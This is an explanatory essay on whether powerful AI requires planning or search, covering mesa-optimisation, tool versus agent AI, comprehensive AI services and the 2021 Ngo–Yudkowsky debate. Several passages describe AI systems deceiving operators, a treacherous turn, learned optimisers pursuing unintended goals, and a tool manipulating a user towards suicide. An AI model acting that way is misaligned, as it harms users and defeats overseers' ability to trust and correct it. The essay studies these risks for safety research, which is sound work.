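# Do Dangerous or Useful AI Capabilities Require Planning?

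## What counts as planning, search and reflex

Planning means working out, before acting, which actions will lead to a wanted result. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a system must plan to be very useful or very dangerous. Some think an AI could do decisive work with skills that resemble reflexes, or with skills limited to one subject or a short time span. They usually have in mind research on making AI systems do what people intend, or some act that stops others from building a dangerous AI. If they are right, developers could get this help from systems that pursue no goals in the wider world, before anyone builds a system that does.

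Others hold that work this hard requires search, meaning that the system has to consider possible plans, predict where each one leads and keep those that achieve the intended result. In their view, the danger also comes from the search, because a search strong enough to find a working plan for a very hard task will also find plans that involve deceiving the operators, and will rank those plans higher wherever they work better. The researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued opposite sides of this question at length in 2021. A related dispute is about whether an AI's abilities carry over to new situations further than its good behaviour does.

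### Networks, policies and plans

Nearly all the systems in question are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To set the weights, developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. They then run gradient descent, which calculates how the loss changes with each weight (its slope), adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. This procedure depends only on the loss and its slope, so developers cannot tell from a low loss what method the finished network uses.

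A forward pass is one run of a neural network from input to output. A language model makes one forward pass for each token (piece of text) it writes, and each token becomes part of the next input. A policy is a mapping from situations to actions, whatever method is used to choose the action. A chess program's policy maps positions to moves, and a language model's policy maps the text so far to the next token. A reflex-like policy is a learned mapping that doesn't compare alternatives when it runs. Explicit search generates several options, predicts their results, scores them and picks one. To make those predictions, it needs a world model, which is an internal representation of what actions lead to.

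Internal planning is harder to identify. A network plans internally when it represents future steps or outcomes and uses them to choose the present step, although its designers supplied no search program. When a language model does this without showing it in the text, it is called latent planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that being able to predict a future word from a model's internal activity is not enough to establish latent planning. An observer could probably predict many future tokens this way from a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model does not plan. Hanna and Ameisen require an internal representation of the later word to cause the model to write both that word and a lead-in that fits it. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant," a representation of "accountant" must cause the model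 to write "accountant" and also to write "an" where it would otherwise write "a". "The capital of Texas is Austin" probably does not qualify, since a model can produce "is" without representing the capital.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) offers a similar test, which requires that an internal feature point towards a particular future word and that subtracting the feature change the text leading up to that word. Neither definition requires the model to compare possible futures. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) comes closer, since it includes considering several possible continuations in its account of planning. The difference matters because a network could represent a single future word and shape a sentence around it without considering any other.

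### Alignment, generalisation and pivotal acts

Alignment is the property of an AI system that it pursues what its developers or users intend. Generalisation is how far a trained skill or disposition holds in situations unlike those of training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a small example of the two coming apart. Developers train an agent to reach the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score throughout training. The developers then move the agent to mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. It may still go to the doors, or it may navigate skilfully to the red objects, in which case the ability has generalised and the intended aim has not. (It may also just get lost.)

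A pivotal act, as most people in this dispute use the term, is an action large enough to prevent others from later building an AI that destroys the world. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment theory, defines it more broadly as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry still excludes curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, because another developer could build the dangerous AI the next day. One example that qualifies is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them decades or centuries to work on alignment while far less time passes for the rest of the world.

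Arbital guards the definition of "pivotal act" so that merely useful contributions don't count. It describes a sealed program that can only confirm whether chosen theorems have proofs, which is about as narrowly bounded as a useful system could be, and finds no obvious way to save the world with it. The program might advance mathematics and so help alignment research, but Arbital doesn't count this as pivotal because it would be only one of many inputs. It gives Google Maps as an example of an AI that is perfectly safe but not pivotal for anything. Anyone who favours limited systems therefore has to find a pivotal act that an AI could perform without the abilities that make it dangerous. According to the essay *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, many people learned the term from context and never read the definition, which may cause confusion when they argue with people who did. Evidence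 that a reflex-like system is extremely useful doesn't show that it could perform a pivotal act.

### A road map with 1,024 destinations

Suppose every route out of a depot passes through ten junctions, each with a left and a right road. These ten two-way choices lead to 1,024 destinations, numbered from 0 to 1,023. A driver could use any of three devices to find the way.

A table of routes with one row for each of 1,024 destinations and ten turns per row holds 10,240 entries. For destination 613, it returns row 613. A searcher stores the road map and, on request, traces one route after another until one ends at 613, which may take up to 1,024 checks. A compact rule works without storing or comparing routes. It writes the destination as a ten-digit binary number and turns left for each 0 and right for each 1. In binary, 613 is 1001100101, so the driver goes right, left, left, right and so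 on.

A road crew swaps the two roads at the first junction, so the left road now leads where the right one used to. The first entry in every row of the table is wrong, and someone has to make 1,024 corrections. The searcher's map needs only one correction, at that junction. The rule also needs only one, which is to read the first digit the other way round.

A system can handle many different situations without either searching or looking answers up in a table. The compact rule covers all 1,024 destinations and adapts to the swap as easily as the searcher does, but it runs no search. It is a counterexample to arguments for the necessity of search, which often rest on the assumption that a system must do one or the other, so that if no table could cover every situation in a hard task, a system that copes with them must be searching. An experimenter who allowed each device one correction and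 then tested it could identify the table from its answers, but could not tell the searcher from the rule.

The rule works only because this town happens to number its destinations in step with its turns. If the numbers were scattered at random, no short rule would exist, and the driver would need the table or the map. How far a task calls for search therefore depends on how regular the task is and whether anything can find that regularity beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues observe that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training does not favor a network that searches for that game. For a long maze, however, a list of turns takes a lot of space to write down, while a general procedure for finding paths is fairly short and works on other mazes too.

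### Selection and control, direct and amortised

The same paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A trained network that meets this definition is a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser. Behaviour alone does not show whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle very reliably without running any search, because its designer did the searching.

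Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) objects that this definition covers selection but leaves out control, the other half of what people mean by optimisation. A selection process tries one candidate after another, getting feedback on each, and only the final choice counts. A heat-seeking missile is a controller. It senses its target and steers, but it flies only one path and cannot undo a bad turn. Thermostats are simple controllers, and Demski treats plants as very complicated thermostats, which achieve a great deal in complicated surroundings with no visible search. One process can also contain the other. A chess program is a controller because it has one game to play and every move counts, but it uses selection to choose each move, comparing a great many options. Demski regards search inside a controller as the best way anyone knows to build a very powerful controller.

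The distinction between selection and control is blurry, and Demski ends the essay still somewhat confused about it. He suggests that they may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. The distinction still matters for safety. A strong controller might push the world in a bad direction without comparing anything internally. Demski guesses that such a system could be severely misaligned but would not carry out a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it reasons that betrayal would succeed.

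Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) instead distinguishes systems by when they optimise. A direct optimiser works out an answer to each case as it arises. An amortised optimiser uses a lot of compute in training to learn a mapping, which then lets it answer each new case with little compute. A commenter on the essay expressed the difference in notation. After seeing a situation *x*, the direct system looks for the action *y* with the lowest loss *L*(*y*) among all the actions open to it, and returns that action. The amortised system returns *f*(*x*), where *f* is the function that training selected for having the lowest average loss over a set of examples.

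Another commenter gave an example from language models. Suppose developers have a reward model, a network that scores answers. They can have the language model write many answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score, which is direct optimisation. Or they can train the language model on those scores until it tends to write a high-scoring answer on the first attempt, which is amortised optimisation.

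In the road example, the searcher is direct, while the table and the compact rule are both amortised. "Amortised" covers both a list of memorised cases and a rule that captures the whole structure of the problem, though the two generalise very differently. Millidge expected amortised systems to be safer on the whole, because they should stay near the behaviour in their training data, whereas a direct optimiser with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. Millidge also thought systems were likely to mix the two, as the Go program AlphaGo does when it starts its search from a learned guess at good moves. People also mix them, in Millidge's view, doing familiar things automatically and planning when a task is new and they concentrate.

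Training an amortised system might produce a network that runs a direct search internally, which is the weak point Millidge raises in a postscript. Millidge thought this difficult within one forward pass, which has a fixed length and no loops, and somewhat easier across several, where the network can use earlier tokens to store intermediate results. One commenter complained that the possibility undercuts the safety argument and should not have waited for a postscript. The complaint seems fair, since there is least reason to expect an amortised system to stay near its training data when the network has learned to search.

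### Four questions

People on both sides tend to run together four questions that can have different answers.

**Does the task need anyone to compare outcomes?** This question is about the problem, regardless of who or what solves it. A driver can find destination 613 without comparing routes if the destinations are numbered in order. If the numbers are scattered, somebody has to trace the roads at least once, though it could be the person who compiles the table. Much of the debate about "consequentialism" is about this question. There the word means selecting outputs by the outcomes they lead to, by whatever mechanism, and not the ethical theory of that name.

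A system may perform a task that demands a great deal of comparison without doing any itself, because training or a designer did all the comparing in advance. Researchers cannot tell from good results whether the finished system compares anything. They have to look inside the network and intervene on what they find, as they have begun to do with networks that play chess.

**Does training tend to produce a system that compares options?** Several different networks may reach the same low loss, and gradient descent may not find the one a theorist would think of. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model that learns a separate output for every input will never be a learned optimiser, while a training method that looks for the shortest program able to do the task could plausibly produce one. They found it much less clear whether realistic training methods would do so.

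**Is search what makes a system dangerous?** Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and their ultimate fear is an objective that is coherent but unsafe. In a footnote they call the assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The road example gives some reason to doubt that it is necessary, since a table compiled by a hostile searcher would send the driver off the same cliff as the searcher itself. An ordinary chess program suggests that search is not sufficient, since it searches through enormous numbers of positions but has an objective that concerns only the game.

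## Tool AI and the case that training produces search, 2012–2020

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, and donors kept asking about the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), where Yudkowsky worked. The institute expected somebody to build an AI far more intelligent than people, which would reshape the world to maximise a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes), so it wanted a theory of "Friendly" utility functions ready in time. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He thought developers should build a tool instead.

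### Displaying a plan without carrying it out

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it or ask for another. Karnofsky defined a tool as a program that calculates which action would maximise some parameter, based on the data it has, and then shows the user a summary of the calculation. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Programmers can write the display step and leave out the execution step wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and Karnofsky believed that nearly all modern software allowed this separation. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its users.

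This tool does explicit search. In Demski's terms, Karnofsky wanted selection without control. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was therefore about whether search is still dangerous when a person decides whether to act on the resulting plan. He also thought a tool could help people think about alignment so well that all the earlier theory would become obsolete. This is an early form of the claim that an AI could do decisive research without being an agent.

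People had already told Karnofsky that a powerful AI would have to improve itself and would become an agent in doing so. He answered that developers could run the improvement for a fixed number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. Another objection was that a tool would need to act to gather data. He replied that it could work from a fixed data set and recommend what to collect next. Others expected some developer to release an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky granted that this might happen, but doubted that anyone so reckless would use a theory of Friendliness.

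Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, objected that the plain English description of a tool AI hides the difficult parts. A planner can't score every possible action, so it has to invent good candidates, which may take most of the effort on hard problems. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube, but computer scientists needed about 30 years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A tool that beat human answers to such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs. Its answer would depend partly on the score and partly on which candidates its methods could easily generate.

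The display step also has a problem, because users may be unable to understand or check what the tool shows them. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could justify a move only with a tree of billions of move sequences. A biology tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could verify that the protein folds as predicted. Developers could score plans partly on how well the user understands them, but the tool would then be choosing what to tell people based on how it affects them. Yudkowsky borrowed an example of this from a forum commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool reports that he will soon die whatever he does. He then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and fulfills the prediction.

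Karnofsky proposed in the comments that a fixed routine, with no utility function behind it, should print the plan. People would then examine the result, adjust the program and run it again until the plans looked safe. He applied this to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's score refers only to its own sensory data, and that nobody knew how to make it refer to things in the outside world. AIXI also predicts by summing over a huge set of programs, and its users would not know what the representations inside those programs stood for. He doubted that any routine could explain a superhuman plan without considering which statements people would understand.

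Both seem to have a point. A fixed routine removes the cause of the deadly prognosis, because nothing in the tool picks words for their effect, but its output may be as hard for the user to read as Deep Blue's search tree. How much this matters depends on the task. A proof the user can't read is still useful if a simple program can check it, but the user would have to take an unreadable plan for changing the world on trust.

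### Why agents might displace tools

Karnofsky had called tools the normal form of software. Yudkowsky pointed out that most code acts without human approval. A car changes its fuel mix without input from the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued further that users want the job done more than they want advice about it, and that people slow the job down. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, making the program infinitely fast would only double the system's speed. Human oversight can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human errors such as clicks on the wrong square increasingly decided games, and people now mostly help by preparing openings.

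Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system learns more from the same effort if it can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about each question. A medical trial that adjusts as results come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. Gwern adds what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps.

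The economic half of this argument is hard to dispute, although Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of accidents could slow the change. The half about intelligence uses "action" very broadly. Gwern counts a network's choice of which parts of its input to concentrate on as a useful action, but that choice need not affect anything outside the network. The proof also compares the best possible systems, whereas developers have to train real ones, and Gwern concedes that trial and error is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Much of a system's ability could come from learning to predict fixed data, with comparatively little agent training on top.

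That would not settle the safety question either. *Tools want to become agents*, a 2014 forum post, points out that if someone asks a tool AI for the best plan, that plan may well involve using the AI itself as an agent, because the AI is an unusually effective resource. Gwern had regarded the idea of planners hidden inside tools as mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. Years later, Yoshua Bengio nonetheless revived the hope of a useful non-agent with his "Scientist AI".

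### General capability from bounded services

Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to replace the picture of one very intelligent machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he complained that studies of superintelligence usually treated AI as a mind inside a rational agent, an idea first developed to idealise human decision makers. He started instead from how people produce AI systems, through research and development, and use them to perform tasks, or in his terms, provide services. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for a specific task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. A translation service, for instance, stops when it has translated the document.

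No single service of this kind can do everything, but Drexler argued that AI can also gradually take over the tasks that make up research and development, including those involved in making better AI. Someone who needs a new skill could then order a new service, and existing services would design, train and test it. The generality would lie in this capacity to produce services on demand. As Drexler wrote in his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), "Automated service development is general intelligence". Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains that on this model AI progress could accelerate past human abilities before anyone built a single general agent. Drexler expected agents to exist as one class of product among many, but did not think progress depended on them.

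The proposal limits each service to a narrow task but doesn't limit how much it can search within that task, so the services need not be reflex-like. *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence* (Alexander, 2019) raises the risk that people could still order harmful services. Bounded services also wouldn't satisfy an owner who wants a machine to make money by whatever method works, because an agent is better suited to such an open-ended job than a catalogue of services.

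The objection that seems hardest to answer concerns who divides up the work. Suppose a government wants to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Someone or something has to break this aim into bounded tasks, put them in order and revise the plan when part of it fails. If people do it, the whole system is limited by their speed, as Gwern would expect, and by their ideas. If a service does it, that service compares long plans by their results in the world, and a fixed budget doesn't change what it searches for. A defender could answer that the planning service only has to propose plans, which other services and people check. This is Karnofsky's tool with more people and programs examining its output, and Yudkowsky's questions about unreadable plans also apply.

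### Why training might build a searcher

Karnofsky's and Drexler's proposals both rely on developers being able to decide what sort of system they get. Programmers can keep the planning step and the display step apart if they write both themselves, but developers who train a neural network do not write its steps. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a later restatement of the case against tool AI from If Anyone Builds It, mainly argues that engineers cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one, and that training for effectiveness tends to make systems behave more like agents. Hubinger and colleagues had given the most detailed early account of why training might have this effect. They expected gradient descent to produce learned optimisers on some tasks, even when developers had not asked for them.

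"Risks from Learned Optimization" measures optimisation in bits. One bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking one route out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The paper assumes that reliably good performance always requires some minimum number of bits, which can come from tuning the network during training or from search when the network runs. Developers at the time used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favoured a network of finely tuned heuristics with no search inside. The strongest Go, chess and shogi programs were exceptions, because they combined learned heuristics with a hand-written search.

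Variety in the environment favours search because tuning has to cover every possible situation, while a search deals only with the current one. Hubinger and colleagues compare plants with animals. Evolution has to spread its tuning of a plant over all the conditions the plant might meet, so plant behaviour stays simple. An animal with a nervous system can work out some of its behaviour on the spot, using information about where it is.

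Their toy model turns this into an expression. Training chooses the value of *x* that maximises

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*, with *f*(*x*) no larger than *P*.

*P* is the total optimisation that training supplies, in bits, and is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. *N* is the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. *x* is the number of bits that the network's own search contributes in each situation when it runs, and *f*(*x*) is the number of training bits needed to build a search that strong. That leaves *P* − *f*(*x*) bits for tuning, which training divides among the *N* situations. The network can apply its whole search to whichever situation comes up, so *x* is not divided.

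Tuning by one bit in every situation takes *N* bits of training, so strengthening the search is worthwhile as long as one more bit of search takes fewer than *N*. Hubinger and colleagues don't specify *f*. For illustration, suppose that *f*(*x*) = 2ˣ − 1, so that each extra bit of search takes about twice as much training as the last, and that *P* is 1,000 bits.

| Situations (*N*) | Best *x* | Training bits spent on search | Tuning bits per situation | Total per situation | Total with no search |
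|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 13 | 98.7 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 143 | 8.6 | 15.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 0 | 10.0 | 1 |

With ten situations, the best network relies almost entirely on tuning, and search adds less than 3% to what tuning alone would achieve. With a thousand, the best use of the training budget is to put all of it into search, and the result is ten times better than tuning alone. The exact figures depend on the invented *f*, but a larger *N* favours search for any *f*, as long as the budget allows some useful search, because the tuning term shrinks towards zero while the search term stays the same size.

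Pressure to compress can also lead training to produce search, even in an environment with little variety. Training methods tend to favour simple solutions, and a finite network has limited storage. A path-finding procedure is shorter than the list of turns through a long maze, so a preference for short programs could produce a network that solves every maze after training on only one. Search also needs less built-in knowledge about what matters in a situation, because it can work some of this out when the situation arises. But there are other ways to compress a policy, such as the binary rule for the road map, so the argument is strongest for tasks with common structure but no simple formula.

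Hubinger and colleagues also suspect that tasks involving people encourage search. People often choose actions by their expected results, and a network that predicts those choices may develop machinery for reasoning about optimisation that it can then use to optimise. This would matter a lot for systems trained on human writing, though Hubinger and colleagues offer the idea tentatively. One reader objected that being able to reason about a process, such as photosynthesis, does not make a system able to perform it.

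### What would break the argument

The model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, which is a very strong condition. The binary rule covers 1,024 destinations with one policy, so *N* in that town is effectively 1. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the argument by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, made a similar point about GPT-2, an early language model that did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. If tasks share this much, tuning for one improves the others and the case for search weakens. Hubinger and colleagues admit that *N* is vague, because the number of situations in an environment depends on how finely one divides it.

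The work needed to build a search is also assumed not to depend on *N*, because a search algorithm looks much the same wherever it runs. The paper acknowledges that this is only approximately true. A commenter thought it plainly false, because practical searches depend on knowledge of their subject. For example, some logic problems that are very hard in general become easy if they have a special structure, but only for a program that uses that structure. Another objection in the thread was that search carries over to new situations only if the system can tell what its options are, what each leads to and how good the results would be. AlphaZero, the program that plays chess, Go and shogi, could search using the exact rules of each game. For the video games Dota and StarCraft, developers did not use AlphaZero's approach, and their systems' skill appeared to come mostly from training.

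The time a network has also limits how much it can search. If the network in the thousand-situation example has time for only five bits of search, it can pick the best of 32 options. Building that search takes 31 training bits and leaves 969 for tuning, so the total falls from about ten bits per situation to six. Memory lets a network search more, and the text a language model has already written gives it some memory.

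Developers could tighten the limit on purpose by penalising networks for taking longer to run. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to push the work back into training, but they warn that if a learned optimiser appears anyway, the penalty favours one with an objective that is quick to evaluate, which may be a rough substitute for the intended one. In their example from human evolution, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than disliking pain.

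Gradient descent may also fail to find a search algorithm that would work well, because nearly every small step has to lower the loss, and a partly built search algorithm may be no better than none. This problem doesn't arise in the toy model, where training goes straight to the best value of *x*. Larger networks can implement more kinds of algorithm, which makes it more likely that some path of small improvements leads to a search.

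Developers can make learned search less likely by supplying a hand-written search and training the network only to score outcomes, which reduces the benefit of the network learning its own search. They can also keep each system's task narrow, which lowers *N*. Hubinger and colleagues mention Drexler's services as a possible way to do this while still offering everything a general system could. Their argument therefore gives some support to his model, provided the individual services stay narrow.

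This leaves open whether a large enough collection of heuristics could match a system that searches. One commenter thought it could on realistic tasks, given enough training and a big enough network, and guessed that AlphaZero would still play very good chess with its search switched off. A coauthor replied that he believed it would play at about International Master level, well above most players but not superhuman, and suspected that the network was already doing some search internally. Researchers began testing such networks for learned planning only later.

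Another reader constructed a game in which heuristics seem to fail. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of text, and after each turn a hash function scrambles the string into digits. One digit after the tenth turn determines the winner. Because the digits have no usable pattern, a player apparently has to try the possible continuations. The defender of heuristics at first agreed and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them. The defender later wondered whether a network might manage a simpler version of the game.

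The same commenter also objected to the paper's account of the danger, in which a learned optimiser has an objective and a general ability to pursue it. People are capable in new situations without having any single objective, and they change their minds about what they want. If trained systems were like this too, no single mistaken goal would determine what they did in unfamiliar circumstances. A second commenter did not find this reassuring. If an AI were as messy as a person, its developers could not know that it would keep following the norms they had given it, because it might change its mind about those as well.

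## The 2021 debate between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued by typed chat about whether an AI could do decisive research before it could take over the world. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moderated discussions on 5 and 8 September and a third later that month. Much of the argument concerned the first AIs to surpass people, which Ngo thought might be as messy as people. He wanted to know how far Yudkowsky's ideas about search would apply to such AIs.

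Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky from the start that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looked very difficult, but he hoped that AIs would be doing most of that work by then. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, an essay on the debate, both also thought that AIs were likely to malfunction catastrophically unless someone specifically prevented it.

Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any one of his arguments the main one. He argues about whatever the other person doubts, so how much he says about a point shows little about how important it is to him. Much of the transcript is about consequentialism because Ngo questioned it.

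### A deadline and a proposal

Yudkowsky expected that once AI could become dangerously superhuman, there would be, in the best case, a period of three months to two years when only a few developers had it. After that, he thought, too many would have it, and one of them would make it powerful enough to destroy the world. Somebody would have to perform a pivotal act before then. It would have to be an act that people can't manage without AI, since otherwise they could do it now. To show how large an act he meant, Yudkowsky described microscopic machines (nanosystems) that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the chip developers use to train AI. He said he didn't plan to do this and had in mind another act, which he didn't name, for which the AI would be easier to align.

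Ngo proposed using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than having an AI engineer nanosystems, because the AI would have to write code for other AIs and model human psychology in great detail. Those are close to the skills it would need to improve itself and deceive its overseers. He later called the proposal a chicken-and-egg problem, because an AI that could safely do the job would already be aligned. This objection is strong against handing an AI the whole problem, but weaker against using one to contribute results that people can check. People would then have to find whatever those results leave out. Ngo admitted that he had not been very specific about what the AI would do.

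Ngo also suggested that alignment research consisted of solving intellectual problems, which seemed safer than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world. He said a problem becomes dangerous when it requires a powerful mind to think about a subject in which harmful strategies are easy to find once the mind understands it. He guessed that 98% of the first workable alignment method would be keeping the AI from thinking about such subjects, and the other 2% would be letting it think about the one dangerous subject it needed without finding a strategy that kills everyone. Yudkowsky therefore favoured bounding the system narrowly, but he doubted that the bounds could exclude everything dangerous and still leave enough ability for a pivotal act.

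### Understanding without agency

Ngo thought an AI could understand the world much better than people do while being much less of an agent. By agency he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time. He argued that a system trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. His example was GPT-3, which could do a range of reasoning tasks with little sign of agency. He would have been significantly less optimistic if language models had needed to be trained as agents in complex environments before they could reason.

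Ngo argued that people are both intelligent and ambitious because of how they evolved. Their ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings and lived in groups that rewarded seeking power. Genes also carry very little of what parents know, so each child has to learn about the world almost from scratch. Ngo called this the genomic bottleneck and thought it made people more agentic and better at new tasks. A neural network that learns mathematics faces none of these conditions. He also expected an AI as good as Einstein at science to be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world, because evolution did very little to fit human brains for science.

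Yudkowsky accepted the points about evolution and broadly agreed that the scientist would be easier to build. He disputed how far developers could improve its science before the more dangerous ability appeared. He also denied that people want to take over the world only because it resembles things they evolved to do, and Ngo agreed that there were other reasons. In a comment on Ngo's summary, Yudkowsky wrote that men may seek such power for unintelligent reasons, but that sufficiently smart men and women follow the same reasoning towards it. Training an AI on mathematics would remove the evolved drive for power but not this reasoning, if the AI had any large aim to reason from.

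Ngo next imagined an AI that had learned to run scientific experiments lasting hours or days. It might reason very well over that span and still lose track of its task over a week or a month, as GPT-3 did in long texts. It would lack long-term memory, a separate skill, because it never needed it in training. Yudkowsky said that limiting how much an AI can attend to at once, and raising the limit only as far as the task requires, was one of the obvious ways to make a pivotal act less dangerous. But information about past events can leak into whatever the AI still attends to. He also recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, had trained on stretches of roughly 380 tokens and then coped with about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold extension and would have been a little surprised by a hundredfold one. A month is about thirty times as long as a day, so a thirtyfold extension would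 take Ngo's AI from day-long experiments to month-long tasks. But using a longer text is much easier than pursuing an aim for a month, and the Transformer-XL example doesn't show that the ability to pursue an aim extends in the same way.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared Ngo's hopes to trying to train an AI that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. He argued that the pattern training finds for driving red cars will be very close to the one for driving blue cars. Developers can try to make the AI refuse to drive blue cars, but it will still have the ability. In Yudkowsky's view, proving theorems, chipping flint handaxes and manipulating people are also closely related, at least for a mind that learns any of them in a very general way. Natural selection favored human ancestors who could make handaxes and scheme against rivals, and the same genes later enabled humans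 to develop nuclear power, even though nuclear power had never improved any ancestor's fitness.

Yudkowsky was describing what the first workable methods would produce by default, in the short time he expected developers to have. When Ngo's summaries used words like "will", Yudkowsky repeatedly changed them to include this qualification. He did not say that separating the skills was impossible. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, engineers could even build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5.

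The analogy makes the claim clear but gives little reason to believe it. Paint obviously has nothing to do with driving, but Ngo doubted that the difference between mathematics and taking over the world was equally superficial. Yudkowsky's evidence came partly from an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training for many domains. Yudkowsky had pointed out that people design cars without having evolved a part of the brain for it. GPT-3 then generalised more widely, with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued. Ngo agreed that this counted against Hanson but thought it also counted somewhat against Yudkowsky, because GPT-3 could reason across many tasks without much agency. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was an interaction between huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns. He suspected that adding more layers would not produce a true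 artificial general intelligence (AGI), because GPT-3's training didn't reach deep enough problem-solving patterns.

Yudkowsky also argued that someone who doesn't know what two skills have in common will imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can equally lead people to lump skills together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any sentient being both sees and hears. Since ignorance can mislead people in either direction, settling how separate the skills are requires identifying what they share, which Yudkowsky said he had never had much luck explaining.

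### A pivotal act made of theorems

Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC Conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He said a plausible way to save the world would then be to try to build a shallow mind that learned a vast number of proof patterns by playing against itself. With a broad enough memory and a deep enough search, it might not need to understand mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out.

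Yudkowsky said that if anyone found a pivotal act that required an AI only to prove theorems, and not even to explain them to people, it would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. He said the same of an act that required only pattern recognition. Developers would still have to learn how to build such an AI without killing everyone, but he expected this to be a lot easier.

This concession matters because the theorem prover is not a reflex-like policy. Yudkowsky thought it would need an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct its search, although that framework might not need to reason about itself. So in his view, even a superhuman search can be comparatively safe if it is confined to a formal subject and never has to represent people or the rest of the world. He said he could build someone a very safe rock if they could save the world with one, and much of his remaining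 disagreement with Ngo was about whether any such limited search could be pivotal.

Ngo wanted more than this. He had in mind an AI that understood mathematics, and perhaps some sciences, more deeply than people do. Yudkowsky thought a system at the level of a "village idiot" that had trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He also did not think developers could escape the problem with a pivotal act that consisted entirely of predicting text. If the text records deep reasoning by agents, a model that predicts it well enough may acquire the general abilities that developers were trying to avoid.

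### What science adds

Ngo had started with theorem-proving as a clear case and hoped to extend the argument to science. Yudkowsky said that science is harder to make safe, partly because people have to understand and judge the results, which a formal proof doesn't require. Science also requires hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model it. And on many accounts of science, a researcher has to design experiments, which means searching for a set-up whose outcome will distinguish between hypotheses. That is planning in the ordinary sense, even if the AI is only looking for information.

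The table arranges the tasks roughly in the order of danger that Yudkowsky gave them.

| Task | What it requires beyond the tasks above | Yudkowsky's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | A search for a proof that a machine can check | A shallow system might manage it, but he knew of no pivotal act it would allow |
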